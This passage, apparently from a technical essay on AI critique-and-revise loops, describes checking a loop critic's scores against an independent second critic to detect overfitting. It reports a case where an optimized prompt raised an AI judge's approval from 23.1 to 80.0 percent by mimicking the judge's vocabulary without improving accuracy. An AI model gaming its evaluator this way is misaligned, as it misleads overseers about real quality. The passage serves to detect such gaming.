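The developer can track the average scores that the loop's critic and the second critic give the same sample of answers. Wahi's system warns when performance improves on the cases used for optimization but not on held-out cases. Similarly, the developer can stop revising when the loop critic's average rises and the second critic's does not. For example, if the loop critic's average rises from 7.6 to 8.2 while the second critic's falls from 6.6 to 6.5, the developer would keep the earlier answers.

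The evidence for the rule is practical experience, not a controlled comparison. Wahi reports that an optimized prompt raised a judge's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. An independent measure exposed the problem in that case, but it would not expose errors like those in the mathematics experiment, where outside critics also accepted the errors and both averages would have risen.

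Small changes in the averages can also mislead. With 100 answers and one point of noise in each score, an average can move by almost 0.3 points between rounds by chance. The developer should use a larger sample or wait for a second round without progress before discarding revisions.
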